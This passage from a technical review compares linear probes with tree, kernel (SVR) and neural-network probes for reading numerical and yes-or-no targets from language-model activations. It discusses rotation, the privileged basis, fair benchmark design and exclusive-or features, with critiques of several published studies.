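In the earlier example with one coordinate, the last training prompt was at 7 and dated from 2020. A linear probe predicted 2070 for a new prompt at 12. A tree with one prompt per leaf predicts 2020 for that prompt, and would predict the same for a prompt at 100 or 1,000.

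This makes some of Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on a left-out decade impossible for trees to pass. If the training works go up to 2010 and the test works are spread evenly from 2011 to 2020, a tree or forest can do no better than predict 2010 for all of them, which gives an R² of about −3.7. It would score no higher even if one coordinate of the activation were exactly equal to the release year. When the missing decade lies in the middle, a tree can predict a year in the gap only if one of its leaves mixes earlier and later works, so a tree with one work per leaf can't.

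The limit does protect trees from the absurd dates that a linear probe can produce when it extrapolates.

Boosted trees can predict values outside the range of the training targets because they sum the contributions of many trees. Suppose activations of (0, 0) go with 1960 in the training data, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go with 1980. Boosting with one-split trees learns to add 20 years for each coordinate. With enough rounds, its prediction for (1, 1) approaches 2000, which is 20 years later than any training target. But each tree is still constant beyond its last threshold, so in the example with one coordinate, boosted trees would also stay at about 2020 however far the new prompt lay from the training data.

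### Rotating the activations

Suppose the researcher rotates all her activations so that every new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, and all the information in them.

Rotating the activations before fitting doesn't change ridge regression's predictions. If $Q$ is the rotation and $w$ the original weights, applying the weights $Qw$ to the rotated activation $Qx$ gives $Qw\cdot Qx=w\cdot x$. The penalty doesn't change either, because rotation preserves the length of $w$. SVR with a linear or RBF kernel also makes the same predictions, since it uses only dot products or distances, which rotation preserves. This no longer holds if the researcher standardises each coordinate after the rotation, because standardising then stretches the data along different directions from before.

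Rotating the coordinates can change a tree completely. Suppose the target is $x_1$, so one threshold separates early works from late ones. After a 45-degree rotation, the boundary runs diagonally across both new coordinates, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of horizontal and vertical steps. Each step needs another split, and each split leaves fewer examples for the next. Tomita and colleagues point out that forests then need very deep trees, which tend to overfit.

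One strength of trees is that stretching or shifting a coordinate doesn't affect them, because a split depends only on the order of the values along that coordinate. The coordinate near 640 that disrupted the RBF kernel's default bandwidth would not be a problem for a tree.

### Does the residual stream have preferred coordinates?

Whether trees suit the residual stream depends on whether its individual coordinates mean anything, and the transformer's design suggests that they don't. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through trained weight matrices. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting these matrices to compensate would leave the function the model computes unchanged. There is therefore no obvious reason why training would put a feature on one coordinate instead of spreading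 it over all of them.

Other researchers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took values above 6 or below −6 somewhere in the test text.

They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are more common. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the numbers in an activation should look normally distributed. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. The stream therefore has a privileged basis, meaning that its original coordinates are special in some way.

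Elhage and colleagues ruled out the model's normalisation layers as the cause of the privileged basis and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. The privileged basis disappeared in a model with 12 million parameters trained by plain gradient descent instead of Adam. That model is tiny, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

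This evidence only weakly supports using trees as probes, because it shows that some coordinates have extreme values but not that release year or any other target lies along one of them. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models predicted text about as well as the original, but their residual streams lacked the extreme values. A tree probe could therefore score differently on two models that predict text equally well and hold the same information.

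*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) fits random forests and linear probes to the embeddings of several DNA models on 57 classification datasets. For one model, Caduceus, the linear probe did better on 40 of the 57, by an average of 0.023 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper suggests that the geometry of Caduceus's embeddings suits linear classification. But a forest could also do worse because the information is spread over many coordinates, whether or not its form is linear. Refitting the forest after randomly rotating the embeddings would help show how much it relies on the original coordinates.

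### How little one split can explain

A simple case shows how much harder it is for a regression tree to fit a target that is spread over many coordinates. Suppose an activation has $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is their sum. The target then has variance $d$.

The best threshold on any coordinate is its median, 0. Above 0, that coordinate averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and below 0 it averages −0.80. The other coordinates average 0 on both sides, so the two predictions are 0.80 and −0.80. They account for a variance of $2/\pi$, and the share of the target's variance that the split explains is

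$$\frac{2}{\pi d}$$

The first split explains 64% of the target's variance when one coordinate carries the whole target ($d = 1$), 32% when two coordinates share it equally, and about 0.016% when 4,096 do.

The algorithm also has to find such a split among thousands that look good by chance. Suppose the researcher trains on all 5,000 of her prompts. If a coordinate has nothing to do with the target, a split at its median still explains 0.02% of the training variance on average, which is already more than 0.016%, because the two groups' averages always differ a little by chance. The best of 4,096 irrelevant coordinates explains roughly 0.3%, or between 0.4% and 0.5% if the algorithm may choose any threshold. When the target is a sum of all the coordinates, every split is slightly useful, but nearly all of the gain the algorithm measures is due to chance and won't recur on new prompts.

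More splits don't solve the problem. With at least five prompts per leaf, a tree can have at most 1,000 leaves, so each prediction from a balanced tree depends on about ten splits. Ten splits on ten different coordinates explain about 0.16% of the variance. The random error in a five-prompt average has about a fifth of the target's variance, so R² on new prompts would be about −0.2 or lower. Ordinary least squares would recover all 4,096 weights exactly from the same prompts and reach an R² of 1, because this target has no noise and there are more prompts than coordinates.

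Trees do better on real activations because the coordinates are correlated. If a coordinate and the target are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the best split on that coordinate explains $2\rho^2/\pi$ of the target's variance. A correlation of 0.3 gives 5.7%, far more than chance would produce. A tree can then learn something about the target, though it still uses the other coordinates less efficiently than a weighted sum does.

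### Principal components and oblique splits

One remedy is to change the coordinates before fitting the tree, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends considering principal component analysis or a similar method for this. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They rotate with the data, so a tree that uses them no longer depends on how the network oriented its residual stream.

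Keeping only the first 50 components also leaves fewer chances for a split to look useful by chance. In the example with 5,000 prompts, the best accidental split at a median would explain about 0.1% instead of 0.3%. But the method chooses components without using the target, so it may discard the direction that represents release year if activations hardly vary along it. Principal components wouldn't help with the sum of independent coordinates, because the variance there is the same in every direction.

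Another remedy is to let the tree split on weighted sums of coordinates. Such splits are called oblique because the boundary no longer has to run parallel to an axis. Tomita and colleagues show that the many versions differ mainly in how they choose the weights:

- Forest-RC picks a few coordinates at random for each candidate split and gives them random weights between −1 and 1.
- Random rotation forests rotate the data at random before growing each tree.
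- Rotation forests use principal components.
- Canonical correlation forests look for the weighted sum that correlates best with the target.

Their own method, Lumberjack, adds and subtracts small random sets of coordinates. They report that it was significantly more accurate than random forests and gradient boosting on standard classification benchmarks. They also cite earlier work in which Forest-RC did much better than random rotation, and suggest that mixing all the coordinates is harmful when many are irrelevant.

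Random weights also don't help much when a release year is spread over thousands of coordinates. For the sum of 4,096 coordinates, a split along a random direction explains 0.016% of the variance on average, the same as a split on one coordinate.

The tree needs a direction that depends on the target. With a single numerical target, the least-squares fit is the weighted sum that correlates best with the target, so the first split of a canonical correlation tree is a threshold on the output of a linear probe. In the example, this split would explain 64% of the variance. Each side then has about 2,500 prompts, fewer than the 4,096 weights, so the next least-squares fit has infinitely many solutions. An oblique tree on activations therefore needs a ridge penalty or a smaller set of coordinates at each split.

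### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Trees make more sense when each coordinate has its own meaning. The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers are better candidates than the coordinates of the residual stream, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change what the network computes.

A sparse autoencoder provides another set of inputs. It is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Its latents are the strengths of these directions, and most of them are zero for any given input. If one latent were active for music of the 1960s and another for silent films, a tree could use each with a single split.

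Using many latents adds surprisingly little risk of lucky splits. By the calculation above, a million irrelevant latents would raise the best accidental split at a median from about 0.3% to 0.5%. But an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly and may lose some information about the target. The latents might also make the target easier for any probe to predict, so a fair comparison needs a linear probe on the same latents.

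### A random forest on neuron gradients

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, fitted random forests to the gradients of neurons in Llama2-7B instead of their activations. For each neuron, they estimated how much a small increase in its activation would change the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. They then gave the forest the index of the answer with the largest gradient as that neuron's feature.

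The forest could use all 352,256 such neurons in the model, and had 100 trees with no limit on depth. The benchmark covered 22 tasks, most with 6,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Zhao and colleagues compared the forest with a majority vote among the neurons whose gradients were most consistently highest or lowest for the correct answer. They also recorded how often the language model's most probable answer was right.

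These are the accuracies on seven of the tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Random guess | Model's own answer | Majority vote | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 25.0% | 49.5% | 69.0% | 83.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 33.3% | 35.6% | 55.9% | 67.4% |
| Fact-checking | 50.0% | 65.3% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Part of speech | 25.0% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
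| Most likely next event | 25.0% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 51.6% |
| Year in which a fact was true | 25.0% | 24.3% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Star rating of a product review | 20.0% | 37.5% | 46.8% | 100% |

The last two rows are hard to believe. A star rating depends on the reviewer's standards as well as on the text, so no method should get 1,000 out of 1,000 right. The forest has a perfect score on eight of the 22 tasks, and on eight when the prompt includes worked examples, though not the same eight. Adding worked examples lowers the forest's accuracy from 100% to 74.6% on one test of factual knowledge and raises it from 77.4% to 100% on part-of-speech tagging in several languages. Zhao and colleagues don't explain these scores. Possible causes include a leak of the correct answers into the features and an overlap between training and test questions.

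On the 14 tasks without a perfect score in the first setting, the forest averages 71%, the majority vote 59% and the model's own answers 47%. The cause of the perfect scores may also have raised the forest's 71% average.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the forest's advantage to dependencies between neurons, which a tree can represent but a vote can't. To study this, they fixed a set of 1,024 neurons and used fewer trees as they increased the maximum depth. The best depth was 4 for commonsense questions, 32 for two tests of factual knowledge and 256 for recognising paraphrases. They conclude that flatter trees work better for factual tasks and deeper trees for linguistic ones. But the best depth for the question about years, which is also factual, was 1,024, the largest they tried. A limit that high hardly restricts a tree trained on 6,000 examples, and they used only one tree at that depth,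 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The forest also used far more neurons than the vote (91,290 versus 4 for part-of-speech tagging). Part of its advantage may come from using more neurons or from weighting them unequally, and a linear classifier can do both. A penalised linear classifier on the same features would show how much of the gain depends on using trees, but Zhao and colleagues compared the forest only with votes and the model's own answers.

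## Measured accuracy against linear probes

Researchers comparing nonlinear and linear probes on language-model activations have mostly found small differences, and a tuned linear probe often does better. Most of these results are for classification. When the differences are this small, the design of the comparison can determine which probe scores higher.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose the researcher with 5,000 songs, films and books wants to know whether an RBF probe predicts release years better than ridge regression. Both probes need the same training and test prompts, because one set of 1,000 test works may happen to contain more obscure titles than another.

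The experimenter also has to decide which works to hold out together. Most performers release their songs within a limited period, so a probe can predict release years well by identifying the performer. Suppose the release years of a typical performer's songs have a standard deviation of 5 years, compared with 20 years for the whole test set. A probe that identifies each performer and predicts that performer's average year then scores an R² of about 0.94, even if the activations contain no information about the dates of individual songs. A random split allows this because most test songs have a performer who also appears in the training data. Keeping all of a performer's songs on the same side of the split prevents it. Linear and nonlinear probes may rely on the performer's identity to different degrees, so a random split can change their ranking as well as their scores.

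Giving every probe the same number of tuning trials favours the one with the fewest settings. Ridge regression has one setting, $\lambda$, and ten values cover its plausible range fairly well. RBF SVR has three ($C$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$). Ten random combinations of these have only a 40% chance of including at least one of the best 5%, and raising that chance to 90% takes 45 combinations.

Some comparisons fix the probes' settings instead of searching for the best ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fits several probes that classify statements as true or false, including logistic regression (a linear classifier), an MLP and a support vector machine, the classification counterpart of SVR. The MLP always has hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units. The support vector machine's main setting, $\nu$, is fixed at 0.5, which makes at least half of the training examples support vectors.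 The paper reports that later experiments supported this value. But without a search, a gap in accuracy between two probes may only mean that one probe's settings suited the data better.

The last requirement is an interval on the difference between the two probes' scores. Suppose ridge regression has an average squared error of 100 on the 1,000 test works and the RBF probe has 96. If the variance of the test years is 400, R² is 0.75 for ridge regression and 0.76 for the RBF probe. If the researcher treats the two errors as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in R² runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, so she can't conclude that either probe is more accurate.

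But the errors aren't independent, because both probes tend to miss on the same works. If their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, and she averages the difference in squared error for each work, the interval shrinks to between 0.0005 and 0.0195. The RBF probe is then probably better, but only slightly. If the test set contains several songs by each performer, she should compute the interval by resampling whole performers, because songs by the same performer aren't independent evidence.

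### The quiver of arrows

A nonlinear probe may predict some targets better than a linear probe and others worse. Someone who could use either needs to know whether having the extra option improves predictions on new data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this called the quiver of arrows, where each arrow is a method and the quiver is the set of available methods.

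The researcher fits every method in the quiver, picks the one with the best score on validation data, and records that method's score on test data. She then adds the new method and repeats the procedure. If $P$ is the original quiver, $P'$ is the enlarged one, and $p_*(P)$ is the method picked from $P$, the value of the addition is

$$\Delta=\text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p_*(P')}-\text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p_*(P)}$$

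AUC, sometimes written AUROC, is the usual score for a yes-or-no classifier. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For a numerical target, R² can replace AUC in the formula.

Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data, while boosted trees have 0.94 and 0.90. Adding the trees changes the choice from logistic regression to trees, so $\Delta$ is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02. If the trees had scored 0.92 on validation data, logistic regression would remain the choice and $\Delta$ would be 0, whatever the trees scored on test data. An extra method can therefore make predictions worse, and it helps only if we can tell from validation data when to use it.

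Kantamneni and colleagues used the test to evaluate linear probes on the latents of sparse autoencoders. With plentiful, balanced training data, one of these probes had the best validation score on 14 of 113 datasets, and adding them to the set of candidate methods slightly lowered the test AUC.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the researchers, Subhash and Josh, describe how an easier test misled them. Autoencoder probes seemed to win on some datasets with many wrong labels, but only when the researchers compared the highest test scores. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they couldn't reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance. If five equally good probes have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in their test AUC, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.012 too high on average.

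Validation scores can be unreliable for choosing between probes that perform similarly. Kantamneni and colleagues used a fifth of the training data for validation, or about 205 of 1,024 examples. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.9 measured on 205 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.02, so choosing between two probes whose true AUCs differ by 0.005 is not much better than chance. In their tests with very few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, so the choice often depended on a tie-breaking rule.

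### Five methods on 113 datasets

Before adding the autoencoder probes, Kantamneni and colleagues filled the quiver with five methods that use the activations directly:

| Method | How it predicts | Settings searched |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of coordinates, converted to a probability | Size of the penalty, over ten orders of magnitude |
| Principal component regression | Logistic regression without a penalty on the first few components | Up to 100 components |
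| Nearest neighbours | Labels of the most similar training examples | Up to 100 neighbours |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 50 to 250 trees, depth 2 to 5, learning rate 0.001 to 0.1, and five others |
| MLP | Small neural network | 1 to 3 hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, learning rate, penalty on the weights |

The first two methods are linear. Each method got ten trials per dataset. All the datasets have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The activations came from the last token of each prompt at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Each probe had at most 1,024 training examples, and the test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

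Logistic regression had the highest test AUC on more of the 113 datasets than any other method. This is the broadest evidence available on how trees compare with linear probes on language-model activations, but it gives only a ranking, not how much the AUCs differed. With five methods and no ties, a method could rank first by winning on only 24 datasets, and each win could be by a very small margin.

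The size of the datasets helps explain the result. Gemma-2-9B activations have about 3,500 coordinates, more than three times the number of training examples. With so few examples, as with the release years, a linear probe can usually fit the training data perfectly, so a nonlinear probe can do better only by making smaller errors on new examples. With 30,000 examples, a linear probe could no longer fit them all perfectly, and a nonlinear probe might improve on it more.

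The search also put XGBoost and the MLP at some disadvantage. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings for the MLP, out of the 225 that the listed options allow, and ten for XGBoost, which had eight settings to tune. Some of the XGBoost combinations would have been poor, because at a learning rate of 0.001 even 250 trees correct only about a fifth of the initial error, so each tree is fitted to nearly the same errors as the first. The result therefore shows that logistic regression is hard to beat with a modest search, and a longer search might narrow or reverse the gap.

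Classification can also be easy for a linear probe when regression on a related target isn't. In one dataset, the task is to classify whether a place is in Texas. No straight line on a map separates Texas from the other states, yet logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.997. The activations may well have a direction for the state itself, in which case the probe doesn't need the place's latitude or longitude. A high score on this task is therefore little evidence of how accurately a linear probe would predict either coordinate.

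The result agrees with the DNA study described earlier, in which a linear probe usually beat a random forest on one model's embeddings. In both cases, the trees had to split on the original coordinates, which works poorly if the information is spread across many of them.

### MLPs and the strength of the linear baseline

Small neural networks avoid that problem because each hidden unit starts from a weighted sum of all the coordinates. They still gain little over linear probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). The study trains linear and MLP probes to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. It covers four benchmarks and three models whose parameters are stored at reduced precision.

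For each of the 12 combinations, the study reports each probe's AUC at the layer where its average over three training runs is highest. The MLP and linear scores differ by at most 0.005 in ten combinations. The largest gap is 0.010, in the MLP's favour, for the model Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

On the HaluEval-QA benchmark, every probe scored at least 0.997, so no probe could beat another by more than 0.003. TruthfulQA is more informative because the probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925, which left room for a better probe to score higher. The near-tie there is better evidence that the MLP found little that the linear probe missed.

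The choice of linear baseline can matter far more than this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests several probes on 12 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, using the same language model. Its linear probe has a median AUC of 0.814, while the logistic regression scores that Kantamneni and colleagues published for those datasets have a median of 0.944. Both probes use a weighted sum, so the 0.130 difference must come from something else, such as the training procedure, the penalty or the tokens the probe uses.

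The study also tests attention probes, which score every token in the prompt and weight some tokens more than others. One family has a median of 0.969, which is 0.155 above the study's own linear probe but only 0.025 above the published logistic regression. The first comparison alone would suggest that linear probes perform badly on these tasks. The study rightly uses the stronger baseline in its charts, but because that baseline's scores come from another paper, a paired interval is possible only if both papers tested on the same examples.

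Attention probes also have more to work with. Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression reads one activation per prompt, while an attention probe reads all of them, so a higher score may come from the extra tokens and not from the shape of the function. Their own results with a simple attention probe went both ways:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, last token | Attention probe, all tokens |
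|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.903 |
| Moral judgements | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Whether a person is a journalist | 0.961 | 0.935 |
| Whether a person is a politician | 0.981 | 0.954 |

Adding this probe to the baselines also weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. Autoencoder probes that combined all the tokens had beaten baselines that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed both the autoencoder probes and the baselines to use either one token or all of them, the share fell to 8.7%.

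### Two studies of latitude and longitude

Among numerical targets, studies disagree most clearly about location. Gurnee and Tegmark found that nonlinear probes predicted locations from Llama-2's activations little better than linear probes did. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found that nonlinear probes did consistently better in two smaller models, especially in GPT-Neo.

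Chen and colleagues used cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in a public database. They gave each model a prompt asking for a city's latitude and longitude, then trained probes on every layer to predict the two numbers. Their nonlinear probes were neural networks of several depths and widths. The error fell sharply as they widened the hidden layers, then levelled off. Using more than three layers in the probe made little difference. They plot these errors but don't state how large the improvement over the linear probe was.

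The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Gurnee and Tegmark | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Llama-2 family | DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
| Activation used | Last token of the name | Average over all the tokens |
| Linear probe | Ridge regression with a tuned penalty | Least squares with no penalty, or gradient descent on distance |
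| Error measure | Squared error | Squared error and distance on the globe |

The missing penalty could account for some of the disagreement. In the idealised setting that Hastie and colleagues analysed, unpenalised least squares with fewer coordinates than examples has an expected extra error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is again the number of coordinates divided by the number of training examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With ten cities per coordinate, the extra error is 11% of the noise variance and a penalty would change little. With two cities per coordinate, it is 100%, and a nonlinear probe could win simply by overfitting less.

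Chen and colleagues' second linear probe minimises distance on the globe. This problem can't be solved directly, so they trained the probe by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. If the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent can take very long to find the best weights along the directions with less variation. The probe may therefore score lower than the best weighted sum would.

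The city names are another possible cause. Many cities share a name, so Chen and colleagues added the administrative district, as in "London, Ontario". They scored the probes by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the cities and testing on the rest. Unless all the cities in a district were in the same fold, a probe could learn where Ontario is from other cities there and place London nearby. This is the same shortcut as recognising a performer to guess a song's year. A neural network may be better than a linear probe at memorising the positions of many districts. Holding out whole districts or countries would show how much this matters.

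Longitude is also an awkward target for a linear probe. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are 10 degrees apart on the globe, but their longitudes differ by 350 when written as 178 and −172. Chen and colleagues introduced the distance measure partly for this reason.

A linear probe can still predict longitude poorly under a different error measure, however. Suppose a language model represents longitude $\theta$ as a point on a circle, with $\cos\theta$ along one direction and $\sin\theta$ along another. A linear probe can recover both exactly, but if places were spread evenly around the globe, the best weighted sum of the two would predict $\theta$ with an R² of only 0.61. A nonlinear probe could get close to 1, but a linear probe could do just as well if the targets were $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Gurnee and Tegmark also predicted latitude and longitude, so the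 choice of target can't explain the disagreement by itself. It could still add to the gap if the smaller models represent location more like a globe than a flat map.

Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that more accurate predictions were possible than their linear probes made, but they haven't shown that a well-tuned linear probe on the same activations would also fall short. The most direct test would be to run ridge regression on their data with whole countries held out.

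### Ridge regression and SVR on brain signals

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), a study of language learning, compares ridge regression with SVR using brain signals instead of a language model's activations. The target is a numerical measure of how well people generalise what they have learned, taken on the seventh day. The inputs are brain signals from the first day and the participants' responses from the first two days.

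The comparison meets most of the requirements for fairness. It tests each probe on participants who played no part in training, and it selects the principal components and the settings using only the training participants. It also runs both methods on two sets of brain locations. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Brain locations | Ridge regression | SVR |
|---|---|---|
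| First set | 0.26 (p = 0.008) | 0.10 (p = 0.338) |
| Second set | 0.27 (p = 0.006) | 0.18 (p = 0.075) |

Ridge regression's predictions are statistically significant in both cases, and SVR's are in neither. But each p-value tests only whether one method has any predictive power, so the table doesn't establish that ridge regression is better than SVR. For example, the difference of 0.09 on the second set could easily be due to chance.

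The correlations and p-values imply about 100 participants. With that many, the standard error of the difference between two small correlations is about 0.10 if the two methods' predictions correlate at 0.5, and about 0.045 if they correlate at 0.9. The gap of 0.16 on the first set would be unremarkable if the predictions correlate at 0.5, but strong evidence of a difference if they correlate at 0.9. A paired test would show which applies.

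The result does not support the idea that SVR's tolerance for outliers helps on small, noisy datasets. It is weaker evidence about nonlinearity, because the caption reporting the scores does not specify a kernel, so the SVR may have been linear.

### Accuracy when the test data change

People often apply a probe to inputs unlike those it was trained on, and validation data drawn from the training set can't show which probe will perform best on them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore dropped the quiver test for this part of their study and compared logistic regression with one autoencoder probe.

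Eight datasets had altered test examples. Some test sets were in another language, some replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or changed the spelling of names, and two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical implication. The autoencoder probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did. For instance, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French prompts because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

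The experiment shows that two probes with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data can differ widely on new data. Both kinds of probe were linear, so it doesn't show how trees or kernels would have done. Linear probes can also fail badly on new data, as Yuchi and colleagues' did after a change of notation.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests five probes on the activations of three language models. The probes predict the language level of an essay's author on the CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Linear regression and ordinal regression place the essays along a single direction, while logistic regression treats the levels as separate classes. The other two probes are nonlinear, with a hidden layer. One predicts a single number, and the other predicts a probability for each level.

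As the paper's title indicates, the probes fail to generalise from one collection of learners' essays to another. Adding a hidden layer evidently didn't solve the problem, and the reason may be that a nonlinear probe fits more closely to how the first collection was gathered. Suppose that advanced learners in that collection write longer essays, and that length rises quickly at the lower levels and slowly at the higher ones. A nonlinear probe can follow this curve and will beat a linear probe on held-out essays from the same collection. If every essay in the second collection has about 200 words, length no longer indicates level, and the nonlinear probe loses its advantage.

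Researchers who expect the inputs to change should therefore hold out whole collections, just as they hold out whole performers or districts. With only two or three collections, however, the estimate is rough, because each collection counts as little more than one observation.

### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have fitted linear regression, SVR and regression trees to the same language-model activations and compared how well they predict a numerical target. Kantamneni and colleagues compare trees with linear probes, but only for classification, and they don't test support vector methods. The brain study compares SVR with ridge regression but doesn't use trees or a language model.

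The release-year data would be enough for a first attempt. The researcher could fit ridge regression, SVR with linear and RBF kernels, a random forest and boosted trees to the same 4,000 prompts, keeping each performer's works together when splitting the data. Including both versions of SVR would separate the effect of the tolerance loss from that of the kernel. Fitting the trees once to the original coordinates and once to principal components would show how much accuracy they lose when information is spread across many coordinates. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 test works are enough to detect a difference in R² of about 0.01 if the probes' errors have a correlation of 0.95, though she would need more if many works share a performer.

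## Targets that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can fail on information that the activations contain. Suppose a language model encodes a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. A linear probe can recover both, but the distance from that city to London isn't a weighted sum of them, so a probe for distance has to compute a nonlinear function. In other cases the encoding itself is curved. If a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, no single direction puts them in order from Monday to Sunday.

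A nonlinear probe may succeed in both situations. Often the researcher can also keep the linear probe and change the target.

### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. For example, whether a statement about a city is true depends on whether the city is in the country named and on whether the statement contains "not":

| Statement | City is in the country ($a$) | Contains "not" ($b$) | Statement is true ($y$) |
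|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is in France | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rome is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is in France | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In this coding, $y=-ab$. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, half of the statements with $a=1$ are true, and so are half of those with $a=-1$, so $y$ is uncorrelated with $a$. Likewise, $y$ is uncorrelated with $b$. The best linear fit therefore gives both features zero weight and predicts 0 for every statement. Its R² is 0, even though $a$ and $b$ together determine $y$ exactly.

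An RBF probe can fit this target. With two coordinates, scikit-learn's default $\gamma$ is 1/2, so two statements that differ in one feature have a similarity of exp(−2), or 0.135, and two that differ in both have a similarity of 0.018. If the true statements get the coefficient $c$ and the false ones $-c$, the prediction for a true statement is

$$c\,(1-2\times0.135+0.018)=0.748\,c$$

and the prediction for a false one is the negative of that. Setting $c$ to 1.34 fits all four.

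The fit gets much harder if $a$ and $b$ are two of 4,096 standardised coordinates. For features that equal 1 or −1, the RBF kernel's weight on the product of two features is $\tanh 2\gamma$ times its weight on either feature alone. With the default $\gamma$, that ratio is 0.76 for two coordinates but about 0.0005 for 4,096. The RBF probe is then nearly linear, as in the earlier calculation, and misses the exclusive-or for the same reason as a linear probe. Reducing the activations to a few principal components would help if those components keep both features.

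A regression tree can fit this target with two levels by splitting on $a$ and then splitting each side on $b$, so that each of the four leaves contains one kind of statement. But a greedy search is unlikely to find these splits, because splitting on $a$ alone leaves half of the statements on each side true and doesn't reduce the error. With 4,096 coordinates, some irrelevant one will look slightly better by chance, and the probability that the first split is on $a$ or $b$ is about 2 in 4,096. Boosted trees with one split each can't fit the target at all, since their prediction is a sum of functions of single coordinates.

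An MLP probe can compute $y$ with two hidden units. The ReLU function returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so if one unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ and the other $\text{ReLU}(-a-b)$, their sum is $|a+b|$. This is 2 if the features agree and 0 if they differ, so $y=1-|a+b|$. The method works equally well when the network spreads $a$ and $b$ over the whole activation.

### Exclusive-ors that the network has already computed

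A linear probe can recover the exclusive-or of two features if the network represents it along a separate direction. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B have recovered exclusive-ors of features with no obvious connection, and researchers disagree about why.

One explanation is that the combinations arise by accident. Suppose one neuron in the network happens to compute $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$. Its output is 2 if both features are 1 and otherwise 0, and

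$$ab=2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b)-a-b-1$$

A linear probe with access to $a$, $b$ and this neuron can therefore recover the exclusive-or exactly, even if nothing else in the network uses it. The same can happen whenever the network encodes $a$ slightly differently depending on $b$, for example because the same components carry both features and the features interfere.

Another explanation is that the combinations are useful. A model needs something like an exclusive-or to work out what a sentence containing "not" claims. It might also compute many combinations before later layers have determined which ones matter for the text.

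Neither explanation requires the model to encode every combination. Thirteen independent features give 8,191 products of one or more of them, but LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 coordinates, so linear probes could not recover every product exactly.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. One attempt to reproduce it on another model used two features of product reviews: the name at the start (Alice or Bob) and whether the review was positive. Linear probes classified each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A linear probe using only $a$ and $b$ can classify three of the four combinations correctly, so 75% is weak evidence of a separate direction for the exclusive-or.

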